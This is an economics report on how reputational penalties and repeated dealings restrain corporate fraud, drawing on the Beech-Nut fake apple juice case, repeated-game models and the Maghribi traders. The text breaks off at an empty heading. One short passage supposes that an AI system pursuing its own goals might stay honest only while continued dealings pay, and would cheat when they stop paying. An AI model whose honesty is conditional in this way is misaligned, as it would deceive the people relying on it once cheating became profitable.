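# Reputational penalties and repeated dealings as restraints on corporate misconduct

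## What reputation is and how it could keep a business honest

A company caught cheating can lose money in two ways. A court or regulator may make it pay, and the people it does business with may become less willing to deal with it. Customers may buy elsewhere, lenders may charge higher rates, and suppliers may demand cash in advance. Economists call the loss from these reactions a reputational penalty. Many of them think fear of this penalty keeps firms honest in much of the business that courts never examine, because a firm that cheats risks losing future sales.

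### Beech-Nut's apple juice

In 1977 Beech-Nut, an American baby food maker, began buying all its apple juice concentrate from the Universal Juice Company. The price was about 20 percent below the market, according to *U.S. Says Case Sends a Message to Corporate America*, in the Los Angeles Times, and products containing apple juice made up 30 percent of Beech-Nut's sales. Beech-Nut was promoting its food as all natural and labelled the juice as pure fruit juice with no added sugar, but much of it was sugar water.

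The case went to trial, so there is an unusually full record of what the managers knew. The U.S. Department of Justice described it to the Supreme Court in *John F. Lavery, Petitioner v. United States of America* (1989). In 1978 Jerome LiCari, the director of research, warned John Lavery, the vice-president in charge of operations, that the concentrate might be fake. Lavery sent two employees to inspect Universal's blending facilities, and they found a warehouse but nowhere to blend anything. He kept Universal as the supplier and had it sign an agreement meant to protect Beech-Nut from legal claims over the juice. Universal charged far less than anyone else, and Lavery insisted that he would not switch unless tests proved the fraud to the standard of a court of law. He also told LiCari to give such tests a low priority.

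In 1979 outside laboratories found that some lots of the concentrate were mostly corn syrup. A plant manager then told Lavery that 95,000 pounds of the concentrate in stock was fake and suggested asking for the money back. Lavery told him to use it in mixed juices. Two years later a Swiss laboratory reported, unasked, that Beech-Nut's apple juice contained no apple juice. Lavery stopped buying from Universal only in June 1982, when a detective working for a trade body of apple processors told him that a coming lawsuit would expose the company. Even then he had the plant in San Jose, California, keep using the concentrate it had in stock.

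Customers were slow to react. Beech-Nut recalled the juice in November 1982, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) threatened to seize it, yet apple juice sales kept growing for the next four years, according to the company history *Beech-Nut Nutrition Corporation*. In November 1986, a federal grand jury indicted the company, its president, Niels Hoyvald, and Lavery. Within a few months, apple juice sales fell by about 20 percent. Beech-Nut's share of the baby food market fell from over 20 percent in early 1986 to 16 percent in 1987.

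The company pleaded guilty to 215 felony counts and agreed to a $2 million fine, which people at the time described as at least six times any earlier fine under the food and drug law (Food Safety News, *The Justice Department is still enforcing the FDCA*, 2026). New York State collected another $250,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

Analysts had estimated Beech-Nut's 1986 sales at about $125 million, on a market share of 20 percent, so the four points of share it lost were worth roughly $25 million in sales a year if the market stayed the same size. At an assumed profit margin of 10 percent, that is a loss of $2.5 million a year, about as much as the two fines combined. The company paid each fine once, but it took years to win back customers. By 1989 it had recovered part of its share, through a campaign so expensive that it nearly wiped out the profit margin. Nobody knows what share the company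 would have held without the scandal, so the whole drop cannot safely be attributed to lost trust, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the scandal had little to do with it.

### Reputation as something a firm owns

A company's *reputation*, as this report uses the word, is the present value of the better terms the company gets because others expect it to deal honestly. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is the general opinion people have of a company. The definition follows from a 2008 study of companies that falsified their accounts, by Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, with Lee and Martin. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* treats lost reputation as a fall in the present value of a firm's cash flows because investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with it. The *reputational penalty* is the value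 a firm loses when its misconduct is exposed and others trade with it on worse terms or not at all. It is separate from the *legal penalty*, which consists of fines, compensation and settlements. In the study, the reputational penalty was more than seven times as large as the legal penalty.

"Present value" is the sum today that is worth as much as a stream of money arriving later. Suppose that the trust of its customers and lenders brings a firm an extra $3 million in profit every year, starting next year, and that a dollar a year from now is worth 90 cents today. If the stream never ends, the firm's reputation is worth $27 million. If the firm cheats and everyone shuns it for five years, then forgives it completely, the reputational penalty is about $11 million. The penalty therefore depends on how long people stay away, which a firm weighing up a fraud would have to guess in advance.

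A company can have a good reputation in the narrow sense without having one in the everyday sense, and vice versa. An unpopular bank may still borrow cheaply because lenders are confident that it will repay. A well-liked company may gain nothing from its public image if its customers would pay any other seller the same price. Surveys and rankings of admired companies mostly measure opinion, so they are a doubtful guide to what a firm would lose by cheating. Beech-Nut had a reputation in the narrow sense, because parents in a supermarket cannot test apple juice and will choose a jar labelled as pure only if they believe the label.

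Reputational penalties arise when a firm's *trading partners* protect their own interests, even if none of them wants revenge. Trading partners are all those who deal with the firm by choice, whether as customers, suppliers, employees, lenders or investors. A lender who learns that a borrower has falsified its accounts can no longer rely on them, and charges more to cover the risk. A supplier who hears the same news asks for payment on delivery, which also raises the firm's costs.

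The Beech-Nut figures fit this account fairly well. A baby food company keeps a customer for about two years, and the indictment covered juice shipped between 1978 and 1983. Most of the parents who switched brands in 1986 and 1987 were therefore not the ones Beech-Nut had cheated, though some who had since had another child may have been. The fake juice was long gone and these parents had no loss of their own to avenge, but they had reason to wonder about the next jar and could buy another brand from the same shelf. Some may simply have been disgusted, and sales figures don't show whether parents switched out of disgust or caution.

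Reputation can restrain a company even if its customers are only protecting themselves. A restraint that depended on public spirit would probably be weak, because punishing a company is usually a poor use of a person's time and money. One shopper's boycott makes no difference to the company, and everyone shares the benefit of any reform. But avoiding a seller who might cheat you is worth doing even if nobody else does it.

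The drawback is that people protecting themselves respond to their own risk, which may have little to do with how bad the misconduct was. Hoyvald's lawyer argued at sentencing that the juice was harmless. It may well have been, but customers left anyway because the fraud gave them direct reason to doubt Beech-Nut's labels. A far more harmful act might not drive customers away if it had no bearing on the firm's dealings with them.

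### Law, reputation and conscience

Reputation is one of several reasons a firm might behave well. The economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit fraud when they expect to gain more from it than they will lose. Karpoff, in *The Future of Financial Fraud*, divides those losses into three kinds, using a scheme that he and Quentin Dupont call the Trust Triangle. "Third-party" enforcement comes from courts and regulators. "Related-party" enforcement, which includes reputation, comes from the people who trade with the firm. "First-party" enforcement is what a person or an organisation imposes on itself, through conscience or a shared culture in which cheating is shameful.

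Conscience, law and reputation all played a part at Beech-Nut. LiCari had nothing obvious to gain by his warnings, and Lavery at one point threatened to fire him for them. He resigned in 1982 and wrote to the FDA anonymously, signing himself "Johnny Appleseed". His warnings had not stopped the fraud, but his letter helped to bring in the law. The agency was by then looking into fraud across the apple juice trade, according to *Babies and Profit*, in the Los Angeles Times. Customers had ignored a recall, but they took notice when the company was indicted. The lost sales count as a reputational penalty, but prosecutors did a good deal to cause them, and without an investigation customers might have gone on buying the juice.

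When shoppers left, the loss fell on Beech-Nut and its owner, the Swiss food company Nestlé. A manager who does not share in the firm's losses has less reason to care about its reputation than the owners would like. The law also punished the managers themselves. Lavery and Hoyvald were still on paid leave in June 1988 when a judge sentenced each of them to a year and a day in prison and a $100,000 fine. An appeals court later threw out Lavery's convictions under the food and drug law because prosecutors had tried those counts in the wrong district, but it upheld his convictions for mail fraud and conspiracy. Hoyvald later admitted that he had knowingly sold sugar water as juice, and received probation, community service and a fine, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Former Head of Beech-Nut Admits Guilt* (1989).

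It matters which restraint keeps a firm honest, because each fails under different conditions. A firm that is honest only for the sake of its reputation will change when its reputation stops being worth protecting, which might happen because exposure has become unlikely, customers have nowhere else to go, or the firm expects to close. A firm whose staff would be ashamed to cheat might stay honest in all of these cases. While reputation is worth protecting, an observer could not tell the two firms apart.

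Lavery's conduct in 1982 is a clear example of how fear of exposure can change a company's behaviour. The juice was no worse in June than in May, and he had known about it for years, but he acted only when he learned that other people were about to find out. Yet for four years he seems to have thought exposure unlikely enough, and cheap concentrate valuable enough, to carry on. Beech-Nut was also struggling, and changing suppliers might have pushed it towards insolvency. A firm has less reason to protect its reputation with future customers if it may not survive the year.

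Karpoff uses the same framework to ask whether fraud is likely to become more or less common. Technology that lets people trade anonymously, as some uses of blockchain do, makes fraud less risky because the cheat is never named. He thinks most new technology has the opposite effect, because when information is easy to get, frauds come to light sooner and an honest record is worth more. He expects financial fraud to rise during the COVID-19 pandemic but decline in the long run. He bases this forecast on theory because the data conflict. American class actions alleging financial misconduct reached a record in 2019, while the securities regulator's new enforcement actions against listed companies for misrepresentation had levelled off after 2003, and neither series includes undiscovered frauds.

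### People who have nothing to withdraw

Reputation protects trading partners because they can take their business away. An *outsider*, meaning someone whom the firm harms but who does not trade with it, has no business to take. If a factory poisons a river, the people downstream may never have bought anything from it, and those who do buy from it may live a long way off and find the product as good as ever. Customers might leave out of sympathy. Their own interests give them no reason to. (Many studies call such people "third parties", which invites confusion with the "third-party" enforcement of the Trust Triangle, where the third party is the court.)

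Even the apple juice fraud affected outsiders. Honest producers of concentrate presumably lost sales because they could hardly match the price of sugar water. They could not punish Beech-Nut by refusing to buy baby food, but they could hire a detective and prepare a lawsuit. Their detective, not a customer, finally got Lavery to drop the supplier. The babies are an odd case, since they drank the juice but did not buy it. They had some protection because their parents bought it and cared about what they drank.

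Trading partners also have to learn of misconduct before they can punish it. In 1982, while its lawyers stalled the FDA, Beech-Nut quietly shipped the suspect juice abroad, and most of it was gone by the time of the recall. The foreign buyers had good reason to refuse the juice but had not heard that it was suspect.

### The same question about AI systems

This is relevant to AI safety. A profit-seeking firm's aims need not include anyone else's welfare, yet most firms deal honestly most of the time. If they do so mainly because they expect future dealings, then an AI system that pursues its own goals might behave well for the same reason, even if nobody had managed to give it anything like a conscience. That reason would hold only as long as the system expected to gain more from continued trade than from cheating. People it didn't deal with would be in the same position as the apple processors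 and would need some other protection.

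## Models of repeated dealing: when honesty pays and when it stops paying

John Lavery kept Beech-Nut's cheap supplier while exposure seemed unlikely and dropped it when exposure seemed almost certain. Economists study such choices with a *repeated game*, a model in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can react to past conduct. The usual version assumes that the firm cares only about money and that no court enforces its promises. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but they ensure that any honesty in the model comes from the fear of losing trade.

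### The honesty condition

Suppose a firm earns a profit of h in each period it deals honestly, and cheating would add g to its profit once. The cheating becomes known with probability p, and if it does, nobody trades with the firm again. The *discount factor*, d, is the weight, between 0 and 1, on next period's profit, adjusted for the chance that dealings continue that long.

A firm that loses all its trade gives up h next period, which is worth d × h today, then h in the period after, which is worth d² × h, and so on without end. These amounts add up to d × h/(1 − d). Multiplying by the chance of exposure gives the expected loss, so honesty pays if

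p × d × h/(1 − d) ≥ g.

Suppose a firm earns h = 10 per period from honest trade, can gain an extra g = 60 by cheating once, and discounts each future period's profit by a factor d. If d is 0.9 and exposure is certain, cheating costs the firm 90 in lost trade and brings in 60, so the firm stays honest. If only half of all cheating is exposed, the expected loss falls to 45 and the firm cheats. It also cheats if exposure is certain but d is 0.8, because the lost trade is then worth only 40. A firm that gets away with cheating might do it again, but a plan to cheat in every period until exposure beats honesty in exactly the same cases as a plan to cheat once.

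A moderate rise in the chance that the firm will close is enough to lower d from 0.9 to 0.8. At an interest rate of 5 percent, and with a 5 percent chance that the firm will have closed by next year, d is about 0.9. If the chance of closure rises to 16 percent, d falls to 0.8. A firm in moderate financial trouble can therefore have a reason to cheat that it lacked when it was healthy, even if its customers and the risk of exposure haven't changed.

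A period in the model is the time between purchases, so d also depends on how often customers come back. At 10 percent interest a year, a sale next month is worth about 99 percent as much as the same sale today, and a sale in ten years is worth 39 percent as much. A grocer has more reason to fear losing a customer than a roofer does, unless the roofer's customers talk to each other.

The same calculation can include fines. When half of all cheating comes to light, the firm in the example expects to lose 45 in trade, which is 15 too little to keep it honest. A fine of 30, which it would also pay half the time, adds the missing 15. If customers did not punish the firm, as may happen when the only victims are outsiders, the fine would have to be 120.

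Temptation also varies from year to year, and a firm that would be honest in an average year may cheat in a bad one. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, illustrates this with a borrower who can either repay a loan or run off with the money. If every project leaves the borrower 20 cents on the dollar after repayment, Cabral's formula implies that the borrower will repay if d is at least 0.8. If half the projects leave 10 cents and half leave 30, the average is the same, but d has to be at least about 0.82, because running off is most attractive when the current project is poor. Lenders can keep such a borrower honest by lending less in bad times.

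### Why buyers have to pay more than cost

In textbook competition, rivals push the price down until it just covers costs, including a normal return on capital. Then h is zero, and the condition implies that a firm will cheat for any gain because it has nothing to lose.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model a market with conditions highly favourable to reputation. Customers share information at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. Even so, at the competitive price every firm would supply the lowest quality that customers could not detect before buying. Customers would foresee this and refuse to pay for anything better. They would avoid losing money to cheating firms but would be unable to buy a good product.

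Their solution is a price above cost, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived how far above cost it must be. Suppose a good product costs $10 to make, a bad one that looks the same costs $4, and the interest rate is 10 percent a period. A firm that cheats saves $6. An honest firm must earn at least 60 cents a period to make up for forgoing that saving, because 60 cents a period forever is worth $6 at 10 percent. The good product therefore sells for $10.60. In general, the premium is the interest rate multiplied by the difference in cost between the good and bad products.

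The premium is larger if customers are slow to notice bad quality. If they take five periods, a cheat can collect the $6 five times before losing any customers, and under Shapiro's formula the premium rises from 60 cents to about $3.66. Lags that long do occur. Beech-Nut began buying the concentrate in 1977 and did not lose its customers until 1986.

The premium can last because customers who know what quality costs would not believe a rival that offered the same product for $10.30. They can work out that a firm charging that price would gain more by cheating than by keeping its promise, so they would expect the bad product and stay away. On this reasoning, Universal's low price for apple concentrate was a reason to doubt its quality.

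Rivals can still enter at $10.60, but the cost of getting started deters them because it offsets the premium they would earn later. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has no record, so customers will pay only $4 for its first batch even if it is good. The newcomer loses $6 on that batch, which is exactly what the later premiums are worth, so over its whole life it makes no more than a normal return. The $6 buys a reputation, which is an asset the firm can lose. Shapiro warns that anyone who leaves this asset out of the accounts will overstate the firm's rate of return and may wrongly conclude that it has market power.

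In Klein and Leffler's version, firms compete away the premium by buying things that would be worthless to them if they cheated, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. These work like collateral on a loan. They also help customers who don't know what quality costs, which is most customers, because a firm that has visibly sunk a lot of money into its name must expect to earn it back over many years. Klein and Leffler use this to explain why firms pay for advertisements that contain no information about the product.

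The theory does not guarantee that a market for good quality will exist. Customers may not think the better product is worth the premium, especially if they can make do with a larger amount of the inferior one. Klein and Leffler expect people to be more willing to pay the premium for drugs, where quantity is a poor substitute for quality.

A legal minimum standard reduces the premium. If the law bans any version of the product that costs less than $7 to make, a seller who cheats saves only $3, and the premium falls from 60 cents to 30. Shapiro counts this as a benefit, to be weighed against the harm to buyers who would have been happy with the cheap version. Although these models leave out the courts, they show how law can make it cheaper for buyers to rely on reputation.

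### Why honesty is possible but not assured

When the honesty condition holds, a firm does best by being honest if its customers expect honesty and would leave after a fraud, but the condition does not ensure that customers have those expectations. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if the players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone can last as an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of conduct in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

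*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), a survey of the theory, describes a game in which a firm chooses high or low effort each period and a new customer chooses a customised or a standard product. If the firm chooses high effort and the customer buys the customised product, the firm gets 2 and the customer gets 3. Low effort gives the firm 1 more whatever the customer buys, and customers want the customised product only if they expect high effort. If the game is played only once, the firm therefore chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each gets 1, less than either would get with high effort and the customised product.

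When the game repeats for ever, a patient firm can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2. At 2, customers trust the firm and it deserves their trust. At 1, they expect low effort and never buy the customised product, so the firm has no reason to try harder. Working hard for a few years would not change their expectations, because the model gives customers no reason to treat past effort as a sign of future effort.

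The folk theorem has a serious weakness as a predictive theory, because it allows for both an honest industry and a crooked one with the same costs, customers and interest rates. Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Cabral notes that economists first developed many of these models to explain how rival firms keep to secret price agreements. Cartel members keep their promises to each other for fear of losing future profits, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

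Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, name four things that determine how well reputation works. Three of them appear in the honesty condition: how much the seller values future dealings, how fast buyers learn, and how strongly demand responds to what they learn. The fourth is how uncertain buyers are about what kind of seller they face. The models so far have no such uncertainty, because everyone knows that the firm cares only about money. Adding a little uncertainty changes the results a great deal, most of all when the dealings have a fixed end.

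### A known last round

The *last-period problem* is the loss of restraint when a party expects no valuable future dealings. It can begin long before the last period. For example, the firm with h = 10, g = 60, d = 0.9 and certain exposure might know when it will close. If eleven periods of trade remain after the current one, they are worth 61.8 today, which is more than g, so the firm stays honest. If ten remain, they are worth 58.6, which is less than g, so it cheats, even though its customers suspect nothing.

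The problem is worse if customers also know the closing date. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose and will cheat, so customers will not pay for quality. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and customers can foresee that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium, however high, can prevent this.

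They add that this depends on customers knowing a date after which the firm will certainly not trade. If customers know only that the firm will close some day, a premium can still keep it honest, and the discount factor then includes the risk of closure. Even a small doubt about the date may be enough. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible again after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the number, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

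Players may also have doubts about each other. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied a game in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets more than 1, and the cooperator gets less than 0. When the number of rounds is known, two players who care only about their own payoffs will cheat in every round. Yet people in experiments commonly cooperated for at least some of the game, and Kreps and colleagues wanted to know whether self-interest could explain it.

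They supposed that one player, Column, sees a small chance that the other, Row, does not calculate but plays "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the opponent did last. If a calculating Row cheats when tit for tat would have cooperated, Column learns that Row is calculating, the backward argument applies, and both get nothing for the rest of the game. If Row keeps behaving like a tit-for-tat player, cooperation can continue. With many rounds left, continued cooperation is worth far more to Row than one successful cheat.

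Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player cheats has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Suppose that one player, Column, believes there is a one in ten chance that the other plays tit for tat, that cheating a cooperator pays 1.5, and that the cheated cooperator loses 1. Their formula then allows cheating only in about the last 73 rounds, provided the players have not settled into an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another one. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would cooperate for at least the first 900. The formula also overstates how many rounds involve cheating, which should start much later.

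A small doubt about Row's character can delay the last-period problem for most of a long relationship, but it can't remove it, because a calculating Row will cheat in the last round whatever Column believes. Shortly before that, the few remaining rounds are already worth less than the gain from cheating.

Even if Column knows that Row is calculating, Row will keep up the act in the hope that it is working, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Column will pretend to believe it, because both do better that way.

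The kind of doubt matters more. If only one player might enjoy mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that the other does not, both cheat throughout. If both might enjoy it, cooperation becomes possible, though not certain. The possibility that a player follows tit-for-tat does more to sustain cooperation, because such a player retaliates against cheating as well as cooperating.

Applied to business, this suggests that conscience and reputation are connected. A few firms that would never cheat may keep many others honest, because the others want customers to believe that they would never cheat either.

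The same idea rules out the worst outcomes that the folk theorem allows. In the game with the customised product, suppose customers think there is a small chance that the firm always works hard. Each time the firm works hard when they expect low effort, they become more confident that it is the hard-working kind, so they cannot keep expecting low effort forever. Mailath and Samuelson explain that a patient firm therefore cannot be stuck with a payoff near 1, since it could always earn more by building a record of hard work.

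### When customers see only some of what happens

Real customers get imperfect evidence. A fraud may stay hidden, which lowers p, and an honest firm may look guilty because a well-made product fails by chance. If customers always left for good after one failure, every honest firm would eventually go out of business.

Cabral shows that a shorter boycott can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose that a working product is worth 1 to a buyer, that making it properly costs 0.5, that one in ten properly made products fails anyway, and that d is 0.9. A boycott of one period after each failure is too short to deter cheating, but two periods is long enough. Because buyers cannot see how carefully a seller worked, the boycotts that deter cheating also punish honest sellers whose products fail. An honest seller's business is worth about 3.4, compared with 4.0 if buyers could see the care taken.

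Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a firm cannot permanently maintain a reputation for conduct that goes against its immediate interest if customers see only noisy signs of that conduct. In their model, a long-lived firm, which may be committed to one way of acting or may only want profit, sells to a series of customers who each buy once.

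Customers who strongly believe that a firm is honest change their minds only slightly after one bad product. Suppose that an honest firm sells a bad jar one time in ten, and a dishonest firm half the time. After one bad jar, a customer who began with a 50 percent belief that the firm was honest will lower it to 17 percent, while a customer who began at 99 percent will lower it only to 95. A firm with an excellent record therefore loses very little from a single lapse, which gives it a reason to lapse. It has the same reason the next time, and the lapses add up until customers know what kind of firm they are dealing with.

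If customers could see everything a firm did, its first lapse would give it away and bring punishment at once, so the fear of punishment could last indefinitely. Cripps and colleagues allow that a patient firm can profit for a long time from customers' doubts about what kind of firm it is. But they argue that a reputation lasts only if new doubts keep arising, for instance because the kind of firm behind the name can change. The theory is therefore less reassuring than one might expect about a firm that customers have watched for decades and think they know.

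### Selling the name

An owner close to retirement faces a last-period problem even if the firm will continue under someone else. In a 1990 essay, David Kreps suggested that the firm's name can solve this problem. A good name is worth money to the next owner, so the present owner has a reason to keep it good until the sale.

In the running example, a buyer who takes over next period would pay up to 100 for a name that brings in 10 a period for ever, and 100 next period is worth 90 today. An owner about to retire therefore loses as much from exposure as one who means to stay for ever, as long as the cheating comes out before the sale. If it comes out afterwards, the buyer bears the loss.

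Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, observes that reputation stops motivating people as they near retirement, and studies how a market for business names affects their effort. If owners can sell their names privately when they leave, the prospect of a sale can keep them working well until then.

But the firm that buys a good name may not be a good firm. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which customers cannot see that a firm has changed hands, and found no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Some customers will therefore trust a record that a previous owner earned. The trade in names may not depend on secrecy. In Hakenes and Peitz's (2004) model, a reputation can keep its value even when customers see the sale, because they go on to trust the new owner.

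Filipovich (2000) is more pessimistic, finding that in several model economies with poorly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve what people bought and sometimes made it worse. The theoretical case for saleable names is therefore weaker than the simple example suggests. The prospect of selling a name gives its owner a reason to behave well, but the new owner may have bought it to exploit it.

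### Coming back under a new name

Every result so far assumes a *persistent identity*, a link between an actor and its record that the actor cannot easily shed. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat cannot return to the same industry under a new name. If a cheat in the running example could return after three lost periods, the loss would fall from 90 to about 24, far below the gain of 60. The firm would have to stay out for at least eleven periods before cheating stopped paying.

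Making it costly to start again can also deter cheating. If a cheat could return next period under a new name, a setup cost of about 67 would be enough. Cabral gives advertising as an example of such a cost, but notes that any other way of burning money would work equally well, including low introductory prices. Shapiro's newcomers in effect bear this cost when they sell a $10 product for $4.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied cooperation on the Internet, where taking a new name may require only a few keystrokes. In their model, strangers meet at random, and each sees the record attached to the other's name before deciding whether to cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, people can cooperate almost all the time by cheating only those who misbehaved in the previous round. But if people can change names at will, anyone who misbehaves can return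 looking like a newcomer.

If everybody stopped cooperating as soon as anybody cheated, the threat would in theory keep everyone honest, but a single mistake, or one person who enjoys causing trouble, would destroy cooperation for the whole group.

A sturdier response is to treat newcomers badly. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record. These "dues" make an old name worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online trading of cards for the game Magic, where the trader without a record had to mail a card first and hope the other would send one in return.

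The dues imposed on newcomers reduce the gains from cooperation, and they fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players in every period, the loss is about 5 percent of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better. In their model, some loss from distrusting strangers is unavoidable when people can freely change their names.

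Entry fees would let people trust newcomers from the start, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out honest people who are poor.

Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person, using a cryptographic method that keeps it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. People can still take part under ordinary, replaceable names, but others have good reason to distrust them, since anyone honest could get a certified pseudonym.

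## Historical and industry cases of trade held together by reputation

Unlike the models, real markets usually have courts, but researchers have found several trades in which people rely on promises and make little use of the law.

### Manufacturers who kept lawyers out of it

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin. Macaulay reported that companies planned their largest deals carefully but were often careless about routine ones. One maker of packaging checked its orders from a few days in each of four years and found that between 59.5 and 75 percent, depending on the year, had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract. This was risky because the company printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not salvage it if the customer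 backed out.

Customers sometimes cancelled orders. Under contract law, a buyer who cancels owes the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major costs such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. Businessmen therefore held each other to trade customs, which could be much looser than the contract.

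Lawsuits were rare. None of the 12 purchasing agents and 10 sales managers had been through a trial over a contract. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," a purchasing agent told Macaulay. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers. Some buyers sent suppliers report cards, and too many Ds and Fs could get a supplier's salesman or production manager into trouble with his bosses. Reputation also worked more easily here because buyers could test most of these products against a written specification.

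Firms were more willing to sue once a relationship was over. Macaulay thought the contract case businesses most often took to the appeal courts was a dealer's claim that a manufacturer had wrongly ended its franchise. A car dealer who has lost the right to sell Plymouths has no future business with the manufacturer to protect, and may still have to pay the lease on a useless showroom. This is an example of the last-period problem, and dealers turn to the law because the prospect of repeat business no longer protects them.

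Macaulay warned that his sample, which contained 17 machinery makers and no producers of food or textiles, could be badly biased. People describing their own business habits may also exaggerate how decent they are. The firms seldom mentioned the law, but they knew it was there. Macaulay noted that a firm bargains differently when both sides accept that it is claiming a right rather than asking a favour. His interviews show that businesses can trade while rarely using the courts, but they do not show that businesses could trade if there were no courts.

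### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, did business across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A trader in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might ship goods to Palermo for another trader to sell. This agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Some of the traders' letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat stored discarded papers that might contain the name of God.

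Avner Greif, an economist at Stanford, used these papers to argue that the traders had solved the problem largely without courts. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif 1989) describes a "coalition" whose members hired only each other as agents, shared news about agents' conduct, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later needed agents, members could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

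Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used a simple game to explain why a merchant would join a boycott over somebody else's loss. An agent whom other merchants already shun has little future business to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. Merchants therefore join the boycott out of self-interest, but only if they expect others to join too. If they expected others to overlook the offence, the cheat would have as much to lose as any other agent and would be just as safe to hire.

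Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), two economic historians at Cambridge, rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. They pointed out that the traders could go to Jewish courts and, beyond them, to Muslim ones. Many also formed legal partnerships that fixed each partner's share of profits and losses. In the journal version, published under the same title, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) concluded that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed. They accepted that some traders belonged to a looser network of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements but had no clear membership and did not exclude others.

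Much of the argument is about how to read a few letters. In one, Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of taking a Maghribi elder's money, complained that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters. Edwards and Ogilvie noted that the letter mentions a court, and thought the damage to Abun's name merely added to the legal sanctions. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather. He also quoted the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping his business associates or finding new ones. If so, the case is good evidence that traders could be punished through their reputations, though Abun's punishment seems to have continued after he had answered the charge.

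In another case, from around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After going to court several times without getting his money, the merchant threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Yahya wrote that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were withholding it. Edwards and Ogilvie connect the withheld payments with debts owed to his late father's estate and take them as evidence of a working legal system, whereas Greif sees them as collective punishment.

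Legal and reputational pressure both seem to be present here. The accuser used the court, but Yahya's letter suggests that he feared for his name more than he feared the judges. A lawsuit can spread bad news, much as Beech-Nut's indictment did. The debtors who withheld payment are weaker evidence of a boycott, because people who owe money have a selfish reason to welcome an excuse not to pay. Accusers had reputations too, and the leader of the Jewish community in North Africa reassured Yahya that people would remember his accuser's record of such claims.

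Counting lawsuits has not settled how much the traders relied on courts. In a collection of 745 documents, Greif found at most six court papers that might concern trade disputes. Edwards and Ogilvie answered that papers from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the synagogue's store. Greif replied that many Arabic papers did end up there. Some show leading traders using courts over inheritances, but he found hardly any in which they sued their agents.

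Greif acknowledges that a small number of lawsuits could mean either that traders thought the courts useless or that the courts were so effective that few agents dared to cheat. His own theory has the same problem, because a boycott that everyone feared would also leave few traces. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) reports that Goldberg has written that there is no evidence these merchants ever excluded a full-fledged merchant or had the power to do so.

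Greif has better evidence that merchants shared news about each other. About 15 percent of the content of the Maghribi merchants' letters concerned how other traders behaved. By contrast, a historian who read thousands of letters from sixteenth-century Genoese merchants found none that passed on the details of a deal to an outsider. The Maghribi figure is striking by itself, though the comparison is weakened by the five centuries between the two sets of letters.

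The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Greif says he always knew the traders used courts, and that courts helped reputation work by making misconduct public. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, thinks the merchants' collective power over reputations did help enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed. The letters are good evidence that people acted on reports about dealings they had no part in, but much weaker evidence for a closed group with an agreed rule of exclusion.

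Reputation may have worked without such a group. Lisa Bernstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined about 200 of the letters and found many connections among traders within each port and fewer between ports. News could cross this network in a few steps, so a merchant could ask about an agent before hiring him, even if most traders knew nothing about him. Bernstein shows that reputation could have worked this way, but the letters are also compatible with a larger role for courts.

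### Diamond dealers

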